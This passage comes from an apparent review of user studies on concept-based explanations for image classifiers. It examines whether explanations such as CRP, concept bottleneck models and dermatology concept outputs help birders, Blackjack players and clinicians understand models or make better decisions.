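The researchers also excluded people unevenly, removing 21 of the 80 in the concept group and 9 of the 80 in the grid group. If anything, this should have made the concepts look better, since the people who remained were those who had understood the instructions best.

Named concepts might have done better, because words can separate red from round where a highlight can't. The program that draws the animals could supply as many labelled examples of each concept as TCAV needs. Participants already had a list of the five attributes, so naming them would have revealed nothing new. With a real classifier, however, somebody would first have to think of the right attributes, which is the difficulty Adebayo and colleagues found.

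### A border around the picture

People did much better when the feature occupied its own part of the image. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained two networks, one that used a thick black border around photographs and one that the border did not affect. Participants saw pictures with the border and used an explanation to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction.

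The explanations came from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which treats each channel of a layer as a concept. CRP passes the output for a class back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. To produce a heatmap for one concept, it keeps only the share that flows through that channel. People see the heatmap alongside pictures in which the same channel contributed strongly to a prediction, cropped to the parts that mattered.

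With CRP, people recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time when it was present and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time when it was absent. The figures for Grad-CAM were 74.9% and 52.6%. People shown integrated gradients saliency maps were close to guessing in both cases. Each method had only 25 participants, but CRP's advantage in overall accuracy was clearly significant.

People again judged their own understanding poorly. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, and CRP received the lowest ratings for clarity. Even with CRP, people thought the border mattered in more than a quarter of the cases in which it had no influence.

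The task was much easier than the one with the animals. Participants knew about the border from the start and answered a single yes-or-no question, and the border shared no pixels with anything else in the picture. CRAFT's success with huskies and wolves fits this pattern, because the network relied on a background that people could see separately from the animal. So there is reasonable evidence that concept images help people find a feature they can point to. For features that overlap, the only direct test is the flawed one by Sixt and colleagues.

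### Noticing a flaw and minding it

Two studies by the psychologist Romy Müller suggest that people who see that a model uses the background often don't realise that it shouldn't.

The earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), asked 33 people to rate a fictional system for judging whether someone near a railway line was in danger. Müller made the system's explanations by hand. Each consisted of a heatmap and five snippets from other pictures, which supposedly showed what the system had seen. If the original picture showed a person walking on the tracks, the snippets could match it precisely, show people doing various things on the tracks, all show people standing on the tracks, or show people walking in various places. In a final version, they matched only in a surface feature such as blue jeans.

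Participants did not welcome varied actions, although Müller had expected them to see the variety as a sign that the system had learned the general concept of being on the tracks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 62.8 for precise matches, 54.8 for varied actions and 56.6 for a consistently wrong action. Participants paid much more attention to where the person was, and the rating fell to 39.9 when the person's position relative to the tracks varied. Matches in clothing alone received the lowest rating, 31.9.

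The ratings depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the system's decision. When they agreed, an explanation based on clothing, an absurd reason for the decision, still averaged between 44 and 51. When they disagreed, even a precise explanation with relevant concepts averaged only between 33 and 41. This is partly because the instructions let participants choose how to weigh the decision against the concepts. But it also suggests that showing people concepts may not help them spot models that are right for the wrong reasons.

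In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) then tested an irrelevant feature directly. Their 59 participants saw five whole pictures as the explanation for each decision. The pictures either kept a feature of the original scene or varied it. Participants learned beforehand that a feature the system uses will stay the same. The instruction video also warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the system will cope with other pictures.

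| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A system that always picks pictures with the same background is probably using the background, so it should have received lower ratings. Its ratings were slightly higher instead, though the difference could be due to chance. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated the two cases within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and 5 a varied one. When the distance from the tracks varied, people significantly preferred the background to stay the same. That combination is the most worrying because it suggests that the system is detecting the place rather than the danger.

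Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have asked what matters for danger, which is an easier question than what the system uses, and ignored the background because it doesn't affect the danger. This is plausible, but the study can't distinguish people who missed the repeated background from people who noticed it and didn't mind, because participants rated how well the system had done its job and nobody asked them which features it used. They were also novices, and an engineer who has seen models fail in new surroundings might react differently.

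### Scores for a single picture

None of these experiments gave people a complete weighted sum. The studies by Sixt and colleagues and by Müller and Klausing showed only concept images, while Müller's earlier study and the one by Achtibat and colleagues combined them with heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues showed TCAV scores, which describe a whole class. Schrouff and colleagues came closest to a local linear explanation. In their user study, people saw a signed score for each concept in each picture, but these scores need not add up to the model's output.

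The 78 participants saw 40 pictures and predicted whether the network would classify each one as a zebra. The six named concepts included "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape". Seeing concept scores for the class alone had not helped, but the 23 people who also saw the scores for each picture were right 82% of the time, compared with 69% for people without explanations. Their predictions also agreed with one another much more.

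Some participants reported combining the numbers in their heads, giving a concept's score in the picture more weight if the concept was important for the class. This is roughly how a reader would use a weighted sum. The gain of 13 percentage points over no explanation is the most encouraging result for such explanations in this section.

But people could still see the scores for each picture when they predicted the network's answer, so a high score for "striped" could give the answer away. Accuracy rose most, from 66% to 84%, on pictures that the network classified correctly. On the 11 pictures it got wrong, where someone looking for a hidden flaw would most need help, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

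Participants also asked whether the six concepts covered everything the network used. In one example, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, all the scores were close to zero. That could mean the network found no evidence for "zebra", or that it found evidence that none of the concepts measured. A full weighted sum would include a residual, and people could tell from its size which had happened.

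## Do people prefer concept explanations, and do they decide better with them?

Most people who use a model treat its answer as advice on a decision of their own, such as which bird they have photographed or whether to remove a mole. They don't need to predict what the model will answer. How much they like an explanation may not match how much it improves their decision, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

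The most detailed evidence on what people like comes from users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Sunnie Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of them for about an hour each. They chose users ranging from beginners to people who work with birds, and from people who didn't know Merlin uses AI to people who develop AI systems.

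Participants saw three real identifications by the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder could make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Each came with four explanations:

- a heatmap
- similar photographs from the training data
- a list of concepts, such as "long beak", with a coefficient for each and a final score
- prototypes, which are boxes around parts of the user's photograph, each matched to a similar part of a training photograph

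The concept list imitated methods that explain a class as a weighted sum, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, so it was close to a local linear explanation.

Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as a favourite, mostly because they are visual and show where each part is. Concepts were also popular, and participants said that birders identify birds by such features and teach each other the same way. One pointed out that people could check each term in the explanation, and would not believe an identification that listed red feathers if the bird had none. Opinions on heatmaps were the most divided, and a common complaint was that they just highlighted the bird.

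Many of the complaints about the concept list were about the numbers. Seven participants wanted them to be easier to understand, and one asked whether 1.7 was good. Four found the format overwhelming or unattractive. Three liked having a final score, which they took as a sign of the app's confidence. Overall, participants seem to have liked the concepts more than the sum.

Preferences also depend on what information people already have. Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred examples to saliency maps, but many Merlin users found examples uninformative. Merlin already shows photographs of every bird it suggests, so a few more photographs added little.

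Interviews like these can't establish that concept explanations work. Sunnie Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed all four explanations themselves, using clear concepts, unlike many that NMF or a sparse autoencoder finds. Participants didn't identify any birds with the explanations, so the study couldn't measure accuracy. An explanation that resembles human reasoning may also be pleasant to read even if the model works quite differently. Two participants asked whether the app really recognises the concepts first and then the bird. Two others worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would make people more likely to believe that answer.

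### Correcting the model's concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the decisions people made when working with concept bottleneck models. Some participants could correct a concept with a slider and watch the model's answer change. The last step of these models was a small two-layer network, so the explanation showed concept scores without linear weights.

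In the larger of two experiments, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. From the second game on, a model looked at the cards and suggested a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time in testing, and a flawed version did so 81.3% of the time. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy, so luck didn't affect the results. This table gives the share of good moves, leaving out the groups that also saw saliency maps:

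| What people had | Accurate model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move and concepts with sliders, unused | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move and concepts with sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the flawed one. The combined improvement was significant at p = 0.042, but only because Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which does not check whether concepts do harm. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Each group had only 13 people, and their scores varied a good deal. People who did not move the sliders saw much the same thing as the group shown only the concepts, yet scored 4 to 6 points lower.

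Correcting concepts had no clear benefit. Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, and those 23 were not significantly more accurate than the people who didn't (p = 0.195, again one-tailed).

In the second experiment, 12 dermatology experts each looked at ten photographs and judged whether each showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Every expert saw the concepts, so this experiment can't show whether seeing them helped.

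When experts didn't change any concepts, they agreed with the model's first answer 81.8% of the time. When they changed a concept, they agreed with it 65.6% of the time, which is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues infer that using the sliders to change concepts helps people trust the model the right amount. I doubt this, because an expert who already disagrees with the answer has more reason to change a concept. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show that experts agreed with the model on the pictures it got right.

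Koh and colleagues had reduced errors considerably by correcting concepts, but they simulated the corrections with the true labels. When people made the changes, the concepts often became more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not. Furby and colleagues suggest that this is because the model and the experts rely on different concepts. Part of the reason may also be that, by their count, 45 of the experts' 93 changes were made to explore the model or express uncertainty, and such changes need not improve its answer.

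*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a larger pair of experiments, with 705 participants. Concept bottleneck models made people more accurate than they were alone or with an unexplained model, but only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively interacted with the model. A beginner, for example, can see that a bird has a black wing but may not know which species that suggests. The model can help by suggesting a species, and the beginner can check whether it got the wing colour right. People may have trusted the model less when it got concepts wrong.

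The earlier findings that Furby and colleagues summarise are just as mixed. People preferred concept explanations in one experiment but not in three others. Editing the concepts in a system that recommends documents improved its accuracy by 20% to 47%. But when people labelled images with a model's help, choosing which parts of the image the model should use made almost no difference to their accuracy (72.7%, compared with 73.6% when they couldn't choose). They also often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

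### Dermatologists and melanoma

Two larger studies tested concept explanations with doctors who use such concepts every day. In both, clinicians distinguished melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) in magnified photographs of skin. The explanation named features from dermatology, such as "grey patterns", and outlined them on the picture.

The first study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024), had 116 clinicians work in three phases: with no help, with the system's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus its explanation. The second, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), skipped the unaided phase and tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on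 nevi.

| Help | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Diagnosis and concepts | 73.2% | 82.7% |

In a 2024 study, seeing the system's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding concept explanations improved it by less than one more point, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.34). The explanations had a much clearer effect on clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by 12%, and on their trust in the system, which rose by 18%. Clinicians also accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong diagnoses with explanations and 63.0% without, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.126).

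The concepts did improve accuracy in 2025, by 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist saw 16 pictures, so the average gain was a little under half a correct answer per person. Thirty-four people improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the better result, including a more accurate classifier and shorter explanations. The new system showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the old one showed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones.

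The gain may not be due to the concepts. People always saw the pictures first without explanations and then, at least two weeks later, with them, and no group saw the pictures twice without explanations. After that gap, probably not many people remembered individual pictures, but they could still have become better at the task or more used to the system.

The explanations may also simply have made the dermatologists defer to the classifier more. In the cases with eye-tracking data, their agreement with it rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. The classifier's balanced accuracy in testing was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists reached with either kind of help, so following it more often would tend to improve their results even if they were no better at knowing when to overrule it.

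The improvement also doesn't show that people understood the model. The 2024 system diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma features, so its diagnosis followed from the concepts. The 2025 system computed the diagnosis and the features as separate outputs of the same network, so its explanation could name real and useful features that had played no part in the diagnosis. Pointing out grey patterns might well help a dermatologist decide better, whether or not the classifier relied on them.

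Eye-tracking suggests that explanations slow decisions slightly, though the studies don't report decision times. When dermatologists agreed with the classifier, they fixed their eyes on an average of 16.7 points per picture with explanations and 14.2 without. When they disagreed, the averages were 22.7 and 19.6. Fixations lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the explanations added roughly a second of looking per picture.

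### The same explanation, different people

Prototypes, which the Merlin users liked best, have also been tested with clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The model's explanation matched regions of the image to regions of training images, without naming any concepts.

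The clinicians were wrong by 23.5 days on average when they worked alone. Their error fell to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate and to 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation, but the second drop could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Six clinicians did better with the explanation and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. They took 19.6 seconds per image with the explanation and 17.2 seconds without it, but the difference was not significant.

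The researchers also checked whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they moved towards its estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first guess, and didn't when it was no closer. Clinicians did this 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them (p = 0.3).

Unusually, the people who said the explanations had helped were mostly the ones whose estimates had improved. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of any of these.

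*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 reported an increase. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the model got wrong. Two of these reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the studies that reported harm deliberately included cases the model had misclassified, and clinicians followed the model's advice on 86% of them.

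Only six of the review's 51 studies used concepts, so its favourable remarks about concept methods rest on little evidence. The review also overstates the benefit of explanations when it counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions. For example, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans in one of the 23. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction and to 88.5% with a saliency map added, but the second increase was not significant. Most of the benefit came from the model's prediction, as in the melanoma study of 2024.

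### Do experts gain more?

Experts already know the concepts, so they should be better at noticing when an explanation lists a feature that isn't there. They also have less to learn from an explanation, because they would usually have seen the feature themselves. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the results conflict.

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to take the pictures, gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used it were most accurate with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they were also shown the concepts. The 2025 study found no such correlation (−0.08), though it measured experience by years as a dermatologist rather than involvement in dermoscopy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment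 in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

Explanations seem to make laypeople more likely to accept bad advice from an AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations, some of them written by language models, made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These explanations were not sums of concepts, but concepts that a reader can't check could have the same effect.

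None of these experiments gave experts and laypeople the same concept explanations for the same task. The Blackjack players gained more from concepts than the dermatologists did, but anyone can add up a hand of cards, and seeing "polymorphous vessels" in a mole takes training. The difference may have more to do with how easy the concepts are to check than with expertise.

Beginners might also see some of the benefit only later. Fourteen of the 20 Merlin users said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds without the app. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people who had used concept explanations identified new birds more accurately without the model.
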